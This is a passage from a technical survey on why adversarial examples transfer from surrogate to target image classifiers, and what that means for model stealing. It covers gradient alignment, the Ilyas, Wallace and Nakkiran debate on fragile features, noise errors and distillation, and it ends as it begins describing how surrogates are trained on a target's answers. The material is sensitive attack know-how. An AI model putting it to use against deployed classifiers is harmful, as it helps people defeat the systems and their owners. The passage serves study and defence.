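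Photographs occupy a thin part of the space of possible pixel values. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) argues that different models' boundaries are more likely to line up, at least partly, in this region, and attributes poor transfer partly to gradient-based attacks gradually drifting out of it.

### The first-order account

The cost of travelling in the wrong direction has a general formula, which Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* They measure how well an attack transfers by the loss it produces on the target. For a small change $r$, the target's loss rises by approximately $r^\top\nabla_x L_f$. The attacker can't compute $\nabla_x L_f$, so he chooses the $r$ that raises the surrogate's loss fastest. If the change may have length at most $\varepsilon$, that choice is a step of length $\varepsilon$ along the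 surrogate's gradient, and substituting it gives

$$\Delta L_f\;\approx\;\varepsilon\,\frac{(\nabla_x L_g)^\top\nabla_x L_f}{\|\nabla_x L_g\|_2}\;=\;\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L_f\|_2\,R,$$

where $R$ is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The rise in the target's loss is thus the budget times the size of the target's gradient times the alignment.

The size of the surrogate's gradient has cancelled out, so only its direction matters. With full access to the target, $R$ would be 1, so $R$ is the fraction of the white-box effect that transfers. In the two-feature example it is 0.316. A low $R$ can still be useful to an attacker. For a digit image of 784 pixels, a random direction typically has an alignment of about $1/28$, or 0.036. A surrogate with $R=0.25$ therefore gives a quarter of the white-box effect, but about seven times the effect of random noise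 of the same length. With four times the perturbation budget, the attacker could match the white-box effect if the linear approximation held over the longer distance.

This version of the formula assumes a limit on the Euclidean length of the change. FGSM instead limits the change to each pixel, so the signs of the gradient matter more than the angle. The target's loss rises by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the target's pixel gradients, where a pixel's value is subtracted if the surrogate's gradient has a different sign there. If the signs match on pixels that account for 70% of the total magnitude, the attack achieves $70\%-30\%=40\%$ of the loss increase from a white-box attack.

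The gradient norm $\|\nabla_x L_f\|_2$ depends on the target, not the surrogate. A target with large gradients is easier to fool through any surrogate whose gradients point in roughly the same direction, so a high transfer rate may reflect a fragile target as much as a good copy. Demontis and colleagues found that strong regularisation, a training penalty that keeps a model simple, made the gradients smaller and the model harder to attack. They warn against comparing gradient sizes across different kinds of model. For model stealing, attacks should therefore be compared on the same target.

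They tested the account on images of 8s and 9s, with linear classifiers, support vector machines, small neural networks and random forests. Alignment, averaged over unmodified test images, correlated with how similar the changes crafted on the surrogate were to those crafted on the target, and with how close the transferred attack came to the white-box attack's success. Both correlations were statistically significant, and tests on Android malware confirmed the main findings. But they trained the surrogates on separate data with true labels, without querying the target. The experiment therefore supports the formula but doesn't show whether training on the target's answers improves alignment.

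Models that rely on the same features may have aligned gradients even if neither was copied from the other. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) reports that attack transfer between synthetic networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks arranged their features more similarly.

### When the surrogate's loss surface is unreliable

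The formula covers one small step, whereas PGD takes many and tends to finish near a local peak of the surrogate's loss. The attack then works on the target only if the target's loss is high there too. For this reason Demontis and colleagues add another factor, the variability of the surrogate's loss landscape. Imagine retraining the surrogate on a fresh sample from the same source of data. If its loss surface changes a lot, the peak that PGD found was probably an accident of the first sample, and a target trained on different data is unlikely to have it. They measure this as the variance of the surrogate's loss at a fixed input, over different training sets $D$:

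$$V(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_D\big[L_g(x,y)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}_D\big[L_g(x,y)\big]^2.$$

In the digit experiment, where $V$ was estimated from ten training sets, surrogates with higher variance transferred worse. Strongly regularised surrogates generally did better than more flexible ones of the same type, even with only 20% of the surrogate training data, though their adversarial examples needed larger changes. Choosing a strongly regularised surrogate conflicts with the aim of prediction consistency, because it may be too simple to reproduce the target's more unusual mistakes. The attacker would then be giving up some error agreement on natural images for a more reliable loss surface.

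Adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples to resist them, also seems to change how well a surrogate works. According to *Defense That Attacks* (2025), examples crafted on adversarially trained surrogates remain effective against diverse targets, while those crafted on ordinary surrogates are more specific to the surrogate unless the target has a closely related architecture. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that the similarity between two models' adversarial sensitivity was positive among adversarially trained models but near zero whenever either model was an ordinary one. Transfer rates followed the same pattern. Among the adversarially trained models, plain PGD did about as well as an attack designed for transfer, as one would expect if transfer depends mostly on this similarity. The two papers agree that adversarially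 trained models share weaknesses, but not on whether such a surrogate helps against an ordinary target.

The attacker can also change the attack and leave the surrogate alone. He can look for a point where the surrogate's loss stays high in the whole neighbourhood, on the theory that a target with a slightly different surface will have a high loss there too. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, prove a bound that supports this. The attack's expected failure rate on a population of targets is at most the sum of three parts:

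- its worst failure rate on the surrogates anywhere in the neighbourhood;
- a measure of how far surrogates and targets differ;
- an allowance for having only a limited number of surrogates.

The measure of difference resembles $d$ in comparing models only on inputs that already fool the surrogates, but it takes the worst such input instead of an average. With one surrogate, one target and a yes-or-no measure of success, a single input that fools the surrogate but not the target sets the measure to its maximum and makes the bound useless. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) derives a similar inequality, which also combines flatness with the largest gap between the two models' losses near the adversarial example. The evidence for flatness comes more from experiments. Zheng and colleagues report that the attack they built on their theory clearly outperformed 23 others on two image datasets.

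### Bounds from alignment and smoothness

Gradients that are aligned at the starting point may not stay aligned over a longer step. *TRS* (2021), which proposes a way to train groups of models that share few weaknesses, addresses this by assuming that both models are $\beta$-smooth. This means that moving the input by a distance $u$ changes a model's loss gradient by at most $\beta u$, for any label. The attacker may move an input by a Euclidean distance of at most $\varepsilon$. An example counts as a targeted transfer if both models classify the natural input correctly and both classify the crafted input as $t$.

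For the lower bound, let $\eta_f$ and $\eta_g$ be the two models' error rates on natural inputs, and let the attack succeed on the surrogate with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Let $\underline{S}$ be the lowest gradient alignment at any input for any label. Then

$$\Pr[\text{transfer}]\ge(1-\alpha)-(\eta_f+\eta_g)-\frac{\varepsilon(1+\alpha)+c_g(1-\alpha)}{c_f+\varepsilon}-\frac{\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}{c_f+\varepsilon}\sqrt{2-2\underline{S}}.$$

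The constant $c_f$ is computed from the target and $c_g$ from the surrogate. For each input, the calculation starts with the model's lowest loss for any class after the attack and subtracts its loss for class $t$ before the attack. It then adds $\beta\varepsilon^2/2$ for $c_g$, or subtracts it for $c_f$, and divides the result by the size of the model's gradient for class $t$. The constant $c_g$ is the largest of these values over the inputs, and $c_f$ is the smallest. Only $\underline{S}$ compares the two models directly. The bound increases with $\underline{S}$ and decreases as the models become less smooth.

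The bound shows the direction of the effect but gives no useful estimate of its size, at least for very good copies. If surrogate and target are identical, $\underline{S}=1$ and the last term vanishes. Up to the smoothness allowance, $c_f$ is then a minimum and $c_g$ a maximum of the same quantity, so $c_f\le c_g$. The fraction before the last term is therefore at least $1-\alpha$ whenever $c_f+\varepsilon$ is positive, which makes the whole bound zero or less, even though every attack that succeeds on an identical copy also succeeds on the target.

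The upper bound also assumes that neither model's gradient is ever longer than $B$. Let $\xi_f$ and $\xi_g$ be the models' average losses on natural inputs, $\ell_{\min}$ the smallest loss that either gives class $t$ on any natural input, and $\overline{S}$ the highest gradient alignment. Then

$$\Pr[\text{transfer}]\le\frac{\xi_f+\xi_g}{\ell_{\min}-\varepsilon B\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+\overline{S}}{2}}\Big)-\beta\varepsilon^2},$$

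as long as $\varepsilon$ is small enough to keep the denominator positive. The proof uses the fact that no single direction can be close to both gradients if the gradients point apart.

In an invented example with average losses of 0.05 for each model, $\ell_{\min}=2$, $\varepsilon B=0.9$ and $\beta\varepsilon^2=0.1$, the bound is 100% for perfectly aligned gradients and about 28% for perpendicular ones. If the models are less smooth, so that $\beta\varepsilon^2$ is 0.4, the bound for perpendicular gradients exceeds 100% and no longer limits transfer. Misaligned gradients therefore don't guarantee low transfer unless the models are also smooth. *TRS* illustrates this with two jagged boundaries that run close together but cross at right angles almost everywhere, so a short step gets past both.

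Its experiments also support this. A group of CIFAR-10 models trained only to have perpendicular gradients had 0% accuracy under white-box PGD with changes of up to 0.01 per pixel. The full method also penalises large gradients in a neighbourhood of each image, and it kept 50.5% accuracy under the same attack. This comparison doesn't isolate transfer, because smaller gradients would make even a single model harder to attack.

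### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

A surrogate's gradient can point well away from the target's and still produce inputs that fool the target, because many directions can lead to a mistake. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that the number of mutually perpendicular directions that can each have an alignment of at least $a$ with a given gradient is $1/a^2$, rounded down, or the number of input features if that is smaller. Suppose that a full step along the target's gradient raises its loss five times as much as a misclassification requires. If the linear approximation holds, a surrogate whose gradient has an alignment of at least 0.2 with the target's can then fool the target within the same budget, and 25 mutually perpendicular directions can meet that threshold.

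They searched for such directions on MNIST, allowing changes of length up to 5. For two fully connected networks, they found an average of 44.28 perpendicular directions that fooled the source model, and 24.87 of these also fooled the target. Random changes of length 5 within the space spanned by these directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89%. For two convolutional networks, which suit images better, they found 15.18 directions that fooled the source, and only 2.24 of these also fooled the target. Random changes in the spanned space still fooled the target 63% of the time.

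Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between models' boundaries. They started from a test image, moved in a fixed direction, and recorded how far they had gone when each model's label changed. The directions they tried led towards an adversarial example, a random input, or the nearest test image of another class. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the source model's boundary. In the adversarial direction, one network's boundary was 1.64 from the image on average, and the gap to a second network's boundary was 0.32. Going about 20% further than the minimum would therefore cover the average gap, compared with a factor of ten in the two-feature example. When the second network had undergone adversarial training, the gap grew to 0.63, still well within a budget of 5. These distances are consistent with the poor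 transfer of DeepFool's minimal changes.

Some of this transfer does not depend on the particular surrogate. Tramèr and colleagues tested models that distinguish 3s from 7s by shifting each image a fixed distance of 4 along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. This reduced accuracy from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. Attacks built on a stolen surrogate should beat this baseline, which needs no queries to the target.

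Accurate models of the same task don't always share weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic model on the same 3s and 7s, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then altered two central pixels to have the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. A linear model can't use this difference, but a quadratic model can use the product of the two pixels to separate the classes perfectly. Both models remained easy to fool, the linear one by ordinary gradient attacks and the quadratic one by changing the signs of the two pixels, but neither attack worked on the other model. They add that this limit doesn't apply to model theft. An attacker whose copy is close enough to the target can exploit any weakness that a white-box attack could.

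### From natural mistakes to crafted ones

Nothing in these arguments guarantees that a surrogate which repeats the target's natural mistakes will agree with it on crafted inputs. A link appears once natural data vary a little in the directions that attacks use. Return to the two-feature example, but let $x_1$ range evenly from $-1$ to $1$ and $x_2$ from $-0.1$ to $0.1$. Let the true label be positive when $x_1$ exceeds 0.1. The target, which answers positive whenever $x_1$ exceeds 0, is wrong on 5% of inputs. Compare two surrogates of the form $\operatorname{sign}(x_1+c\,x_2)$:

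| Surrogate's weight on $x_2$ | Fidelity | Error agreement | Gradient alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c=3$ | 92.5% | 58% | 0.32 |
| $c=0.3$ | 99.25% | 92.5% | 0.96 |

The target's mistakes all lie close to its boundary, and so do the inputs on which a tilted surrogate disagrees with it. Tilting the surrogate's boundary therefore lowers error agreement far more than it lowers fidelity. For $c=3$, error agreement is barely above the 50% expected by chance. In this setting, a surrogate that repeats most of the target's mistakes must have a boundary nearly parallel to the target's, so attacks crafted on it will transfer.

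How closely real classifiers resemble this example has to be tested. An image can change in thousands of directions, natural images vary very little in many of them, and a few hundred mistakes can't determine the boundary in all of them. A mistake may also come from something, such as a misleading background, that has little to do with the changes an attack makes.

Agreement may depend on the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compared attacks on detectors of faked images. For one attack, transfer depended more on whether the two detectors had the same underlying network, and for another it depended more on shared pretraining and training data. The study didn't measure gradients, so misaligned gradients are only one possible explanation. But if the pattern holds for stolen models, how well a surrogate works for one attack may not predict how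 well it works for another, and researchers will need to test any correlation between agreement and transfer with several attacks on the same target.

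## What a model's mistakes reveal about its features

Suppose the target labels a photograph of a horse in a green field "frog". This mistake is hard to explain unless the target treats green as evidence of a frog. The attacker would have learned little from a correct label, because a classifier could reach it from the horse's legs, mane or outline. A surrogate that learns to repeat the mistake may pick up the same association, and the attacker could then try tinting other images green to fool the target.

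Information theory gives a rough measure of the difference. If a surrogate assigns probability 0.92 to the target being right, a right answer carries $-\log_2 0.92 = 0.12$ bits of information and a wrong one carries $-\log_2 0.08 = 3.64$ bits, about thirty times as much. But this measures only how surprising an answer is. A mistake is worth copying when it follows from a pattern that the target also uses on other inputs. If it comes from a quirk of one training run, learning it may not help the surrogate predict the target on any other input.

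### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that adversarial examples exploit patterns of this kind. They define a feature as any function $h$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. In a task with two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label. It is robustly useful if it still does so after the attacker makes the worst change $\delta$ within his limits:

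$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,h(x)\big]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,h(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is predictive but fragile.

They analyse the idea mathematically for two classes with bell-shaped distributions. In an invented example, each input consists of two measurements. The first, $x_1$, averages $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second, $x_2$, averages only $+0.1$ and $-0.1$, but its standard deviation is 0.05. This makes $x_2$ the better predictor, with a correlation with the label of 0.89, against 0.71 for $x_1$. If an attacker can shift either measurement by up to 0.2, the correlation for $x_1$ falls to 0.57, while the correlation for $x_2$ reverses to $-0.89$.

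The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, which gives $\operatorname{sign}(x_1+40x_2)$. A typical input, $(1, 0.1)$, scores 5. An attacker could bring the score to zero by lowering $x_1$ by 5, or $x_2$ by only 0.125. A second classifier trained on the same kind of data would have similar weights, so the same small change would fool it too. This is how Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer between independently trained models.

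The same example shows how a mistake can reveal information about a model's weights. Every classifier with positive weights on both measurements labels $(1, 0.1)$ correctly, so a correct answer there gives no further information about the weights. But if a target answers $-1$ at $(1,-0.05)$, where the true class is $+1$, its weight on $x_2$ must be more than 20 times its weight on $x_1$. A correct answer at that point would also have been informative, since it would have shown that the ratio was below 20. The attacker learns most from inputs on which the features point to different classes, and a target's mistakes often occur on such inputs.

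### Training on images with apparently wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 to find out whether real photographs contain fragile features. For each training image, they chose a class $t$, used PGD to change the image slightly until the network classified it as $t$, and recorded $t$ as its label. The changes had a length of at most 0.5, an average of about 0.009 per colour value. To a person, the new set would look like normal photographs with the wrong labels. The researchers then trained a new network on this set and tested it on unmodified images with correct labels.

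In one version they picked $t$ at random, and in the other they always used the next class in the list, so all the perturbed cats, for example, had the same wrong label. They repeated both versions on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
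| Perturbed images, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on either dataset. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) offers a less surprising explanation for part of the random-label result. PGD may add faint traces of robust features of class $t$, and Goh calculates that these traces could account for at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy.

This objection is weaker against the next-class version, because the visible content of each training image points to the wrong class. A network that learned only from that content would assign every test image to the next class and get none right. The new network agreed with the true labels on 43.7% of test images and with the shifted labels on 16.2%. When Ilyas and colleagues instead made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, which relies less on fragile features, agreement was 5.8% with the true labels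 and 65.5% with the shifted labels.

They also built images that share a chosen network's features. They started from a random photograph, adjusted its pixels until the network's last hidden layer responded as it did to a second photograph, and gave the result the second photograph's label. A new network trained in the ordinary way on images built from an adversarially trained network reached 85.40% accuracy on normal test images and 48.20% under attacks of length 0.25. With images built from an ordinary network, the figures were 87.68% and 0.82%. The training method was the same in both cases, so the difference in resistance to attack came from the features in the data.

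In model stealing terms, the mislabelled images are crafted queries paired with the first network's answers, nearly all of them mistakes, and the new network is a surrogate trained on those pairs. The experiment is good evidence that such mistakes contain patterns that hold on other images. But Ilyas and colleagues needed the first network's gradients, which a black-box attacker doesn't have, to make the images. They also measured the new network's accuracy, not its agreement with the first network.

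To study transfer more directly, they trained five architectures on the next-class images made with the ResNet-50 and measured each one's accuracy on the normal test set. They also trained the same architectures in the ordinary way and measured how often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled them. The architectures that learned more from the mislabelled images were also fooled more often by the transferred attacks, and the same was true of targeted attacks. This pattern would be expected if both results depend on how readily an architecture picks up the ResNet-50's fragile features. With five architectures, though, some other property that raises both could produce the same ordering.

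### Learning from another model's errors

The perturbations are not necessary. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, part of a discussion of the paper in the online journal Distill, Wallace (2019) reports an experiment with unmodified photographs. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He then ran it on the 50,000 training images, replaced their labels with its predictions, and discarded every image it had classified correctly. This left 18,768 images, all with wrong labels. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set.

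In their reply to Wallace, Ilyas and colleagues use the horse and frog example to explain the result. The first network associates green with frogs, so it labels a horse on grass as a frog. The second network learns the association from that mislabeled image and then labels many real frogs correctly, because frogs are often green.

Wallace also tried images with no correct label. He trained a small network on MNIST digits to 99.1% accuracy and used it to label Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, so that a dress might be labeled "8". A second network trained only on the clothing images and these labels scored 91.04% on real digits, and 94.5% when he rescaled the clothing images to match the brightness statistics of MNIST.

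His smallest example uses 32 points on a plane with random labels. He trained a network to classify all 32 correctly, then moved the points slightly to make adversarial examples. He trained a second network on those examples, labeled with the first network's wrong answers, and it classified 23 of the original points correctly. Because the labels were random, there was no real pattern to learn, and guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time. The second network had most likely recovered part of the first network's boundary.

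Wallace concludes that all these experiments, including the one by Ilyas and colleagues, are forms of distillation, in which one model (the student) is trained to imitate another (the teacher). Ilyas and colleagues agree but say this supports their account. They argue that the student can't be copying the teacher's weights, because their results hold even when the two have different architectures. It must therefore be learning the teacher's features, and it would not generalise if those features didn't. The two readings have much the same implications for an attacker.

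Neither reading implies that mistakes are more valuable than right answers. Wallace gives no result for a network trained on 18,768 images that the first network had labelled correctly, and such a network might well do better than the one trained on mistakes. He also doesn't report how often the two networks agree or whether adversarial examples transfer between them. His first network was also unusual because it was trained for only two passes. It had probably learned only coarse patterns, which led to its many errors. A fully trained target makes far fewer errors, and a larger share of them may be quirks of that network, which would fit the low error agreement that Oliynyk and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

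### Adversarial examples built not to transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, another contribution to the Distill discussion, describes adversarial examples that exploit one network's quirks. He trained a ResNet-18 as the network $f$ to attack, plus ten more, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, from different random starting weights. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and a chosen wrong label $t$, he looked for a nearby image $x'$ that minimises

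$$L_f(x',t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L_{f_i}(x',y).$$

The first term makes $f$ more likely to predict the wrong label, and the second keeps the other ten networks predicting the right one. He then tested the images on newly trained ResNet-18s that were not used to make them. He also repeated the next-class experiment, training new networks on the perturbed images with the labels that $f$ gives them.

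| Attack and limit on the change | Targeted transfer to a new network | Trained on the examples: accuracy on true labels | Trained on the examples: accuracy on next-class labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 per pixel | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, 8/255 per pixel | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, length 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, length 2.5 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

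All four attacks fooled $f$ itself at least 98.6% of the time. But his examples hardly ever transferred, and a network trained on them learned to give each image the next class's label, as a person would from the same set.

These results refute the idea that every adversarial example works by changing a predictive feature, and a simple version of the case for prediction consistency, that a surrogate only has to match the target on enough inputs. Nakkiran's new networks trained on tens of thousands of images, almost all labeled with $f$'s own answers. They gave the correct label on less than 3% of normal photographs, so they must have disagreed with any reasonably accurate target on nearly all of them. They had learned a different rule that fitted the same answers. An attacker who also queried the target on normal photographs would rule out that rule, but nobody in this exchange tested whether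 the surrogate would then learn the target's quirks.

Nakkiran's examples are not evidence against fragile features, because Ilyas and colleagues claimed only that such features cause some of the vulnerability. They point out that his results strengthen the link between these features and transfer. When he removed the part of the perturbation that other networks respond to, he also removed the part from which a new network could learn to classify normal images. The results for ordinary PGD examples fit this pattern less well. With a per-pixel limit, the network trained on PGD examples agreed more with the next-class labels than with the true ones, whereas Ilyas and colleagues found the opposite with a length limit of 0.5. The amount of predictive signal in an adversarial example seems to depend on the attack and its settings.

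Nakkiran also gives a task with no fragile features in any intuitive sense. Each image is all black ($-1$) or all white ($+1$), with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. A simple rule separates the classes even when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 that fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training labels changed its answer on almost every test image when the attacker could change each pixel by only 0.01. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass, the network was robust. The weakness came from fitting the wrong labels, and a copy would share it only if it had learned the same distortions.

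He also objects to the definition. For any robust feature, we can construct a fragile one that agrees with it on all natural data, just as $\operatorname{sign}(x_1)$ and $\operatorname{sign}(x_1+3x_2)$ agree on the line $x_2=0$ in the earlier example. Every dataset therefore has fragile features under this definition. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their formal definition does not exactly capture the intuitive idea, and they rely on the experiments to support their argument.

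Some later work casts doubt on the fragile-feature account of transfer. If attacks transferred only through fragile features, examples crafted on robust classifiers should transfer poorly. But *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), like *Defense That Attacks*, reports that such examples fool ordinary classifiers of other architectures more often than examples crafted on ordinary classifiers do, though beyond some point, making the source more robust makes transfer worse. Its explanation is that different models share robust features more widely than fragile ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) concludes that fragile features taken from supervised classifiers help other models trained the same way but are of little use under other training methods, so they look more like shortcuts specific to one method than facts about the images. Both results are compatible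 with the broader idea that attacks transfer through shared features of some kind, which the 2025 experiments by Stevinson and colleagues with synthetic networks support. A surrogate trained very differently from the target may still share fewer of its weaknesses than their agreement on photographs suggests.

### Errors in random noise

Random noise produces mistakes that no attacker designed, and they turn out to predict how close the nearest adversarial example is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a linear classifier whose boundary lies at distance $d$ from an image. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can change the label, and that part also has standard deviation $\sigma$. The error rate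 $\mu$ is therefore the chance that it exceeds $d$, so

$$\mu=\Phi(-d/\sigma),\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

If noise with $\sigma=0.1$ causes errors 1% of the time, the boundary is 0.23 from the original image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy lies $0.1\sqrt{3072}=5.54$ from the original. That is 24 times the length of the shortest successful attack, yet the noise causes an error only once in 100 tries.

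Ford and colleagues compared the two quantities for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers and found that most images fell close to the linear prediction, even though neural networks have curved boundaries. For one photograph of a panda, an ImageNet classifier labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle" at $\sigma=0.08$. By the formula, the nearest such error should be 0.246 away, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack on the same photograph found an error at only 0.024, so an estimate based on noise errors into one class can badly overstate the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

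Ford and colleagues also give a bound that needs no assumption about the boundary's shape. If a model's error rate on noisy copies of an image is $\mu$, below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. The bound applies to the noisy copies, not the clean image. This distinction matters for an adversarially trained MNIST model, which had become more robust to small changes without becoming more accurate in noise. They attribute this to a boundary that isn't close to linear.

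On this view, ordinary errors and a large number of pixels are enough to explain adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues reply that this doesn't explain why classifiers make errors on noisy images. They suggest that noise disrupts fragile features more than robust ones, which is compatible with the first view.

Ford and colleagues looked at one model at a time, so their results do not show that models with similar error rates in noise share weaknesses. The linear case can be extended to two models. Suppose that a surrogate and a target each mislabel 1% of noisy copies of the same image, with $\sigma=0.1$. Both boundaries are then 0.23 away, but they may face different directions:

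| Gradient alignment | Target's noise errors that the surrogate repeats | Length of the surrogate's attack needed to fool the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | No length is enough |
| 0.5 | 13% | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 54% | 0.26 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.23 |

A surrogate that repeats only about half of the target's noise errors still gives attacks that need to be only 11% longer than the best possible. Even when the surrogate repeats just 13% of the errors, an attack of length 0.47 works, which is less than a tenth of the length of the noise. If real boundaries behave roughly like this, an attacker needs error agreement clearly above chance, but nowhere near perfect. He can check for it with few queries to the target by adding noise to images on his own machine, collecting the copies that the surrogate mislabels, and sending only those to the target.

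### Same mistake or different mistake

When a transferred attack fools the target model, the target may give the same wrong label as the surrogate or a different one. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) measured both outcomes in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They took images that both models classify correctly, attacked the surrogate with either a single gradient step or ten steps of PGD, and kept the examples that fooled it. They then counted how often the target gave the right label, the surrogate's wrong label or another wrong label. The experiments used Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which each have ten classes, with 2,000 test images per comparison.

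Most of the examples that fooled the second model made it predict the same wrong class as the first. If the second model had picked among the nine wrong classes at random, only about 11% would have matched. Some of the excess is expected, because unrelated models also tend to confuse the same classes. But the share of matching mistakes also rose as the two models' boundaries got closer, and its correlation with the distance between them was below $-0.90$ in every case.

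Waseda and colleagues also report a correlation above 0.99 between the rate of same mistakes and the overall transfer rate. A high correlation is unsurprising because same mistakes make up most of the overall rate, so the two would move together even if the rate of different mistakes stayed constant.

Even very similar models made different mistakes. Two networks with the same architecture and starting weights made different mistakes on about 20% of the examples from targeted single-step attacks on STL-10. A network and an earlier version of itself from the same training run also made some different mistakes. Larger perturbations led models to make the same mistake more often, but the rate of different mistakes stayed level or rose.

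Waseda and colleagues explain this by extending the account of fragile features. An attack on a picture of a cat may add some features of dogs and some of frogs. Whether a model labels the picture "dog" or "frog" depends on which of these features it weights more. The researchers report evidence that examples which cause different mistakes contain features of both classes. So two models can share fragile features but make different mistakes because they weight those features differently. This is acceptable to an attacker who wants any error, but a targeted attack also requires the surrogate's weighting to match the target model's.

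None of these models was trained on another's predictions. The results link similarity between models to shared mistakes on adversarial examples, but they don't show how much more similar to the target an attacker's model becomes when it is trained on the target's labels.

### What a student inherits from its teacher

Distillation experiments test that last step. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) trained three ImageNet classifiers for each comparison: a teacher, a student that learned from both the true labels and the teacher, and an independent student that learned from the true labels alone. They used three distillation methods. In the simplest, the student matches the teacher's class probabilities, and in the other two it matches the teacher's internal features.

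They crafted adversarial examples on the teacher from 5,000 test images, kept the roughly 85% that fooled it, and tested those on the students. With a ResNet-50 teacher and ResNet-18 students, the examples fooled the independent student 44.2% of the time and the distilled students 48% to 52%. The examples also fooled distilled students more often when the teacher was a VGG19, an older kind of convolutional network, and the students were either VGG11 or ResNet-18. When the teacher was a vision transformer, which processes images very differently, distillation into a ResNet-18 made no clear difference.

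To test whether distillation had made the students easier to fool in general, Ojha and colleagues attacked the VGG11 students with examples crafted on an unrelated ResNet-18. These examples fooled the distilled and independent students about equally often, so the distilled students' extra weakness was specific to attacks crafted on their teacher.

The effect of distillation was also small. A student with exactly the teacher's weaknesses would be fooled by all of these examples, so distillation closed between 7% and 14% of the gap between 44.2% and 100%. Most of the transfer occurred without distillation, as one would expect if models trained on the same data learn similar features. Each figure is an average of only two training runs. The experiment also differs from an attack with a stolen model in two ways. Ojha and colleagues tested the teacher's adversarial examples on the student, whereas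 a thief uses the copy's examples against the original. Their students also had the true labels and at least the teacher's full probabilities, while many targets return only the top class.

In a second experiment, Ojha and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 teacher to ignore changes in colour, so that it gave an image and its recoloured version the same label 92.5% of the time. An independent student did so 71.3% of the time, and a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities did so 82.1% of the time, although it never saw a recoloured image in training. The matching student's rate was considerably lower when its teacher had no colour training. So a student can learn something about how a teacher responds to altered images from its answers to ordinary ones. Ojha and colleagues suggest that probabilities indicate how far each image is from the teacher's boundary, and that a student that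 matches enough of these distances ends up with a similar boundary. A hard label shows only which side of the boundary an image is on, so a surrogate trained on hard labels would probably inherit less per query.

Adversarial robustness is also hard to transfer through a model's outputs alone. *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) notes that a student can fail to inherit its teacher's robustness even when distillation preserves accuracy. The paper's method preserves robustness by also training the student to match the teacher's input gradients, which a black-box attacker can't observe. A surrogate of a robust target may therefore have weaknesses the target lacks, and small input changes that fool the surrogate may not fool the target.

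## How surrogates are trained to agree with the target

An attacker usually starts with much less than the students in the distillation experiments had. He sends a few seed inputs to the target and trains a surrogate $g$ on the answers. He then chooses or makes new inputs, often with the surrogate's help, and repeats the process until he runs out of queries. In each method, he trains $g$ to reduce the average loss between its outputs and the target's answers. The methods differ mainly in their inputs, which determine which disagreements he finds and can correct.

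### Stepping along the surrogate's gradient

Papernot and colleagues designed their 2016 attack for someone with only hard labels and a handful of examples. In one version they made the seeds themselves, writing ten copies of each digit on a laptop trackpad. After each round of training, they added a shifted copy of every input in the current set $S_k$:

$$S_{k+1}=S_k\cup\big\{x+\lambda\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x g_c(x)\big): x\in S_k\big\}.$$

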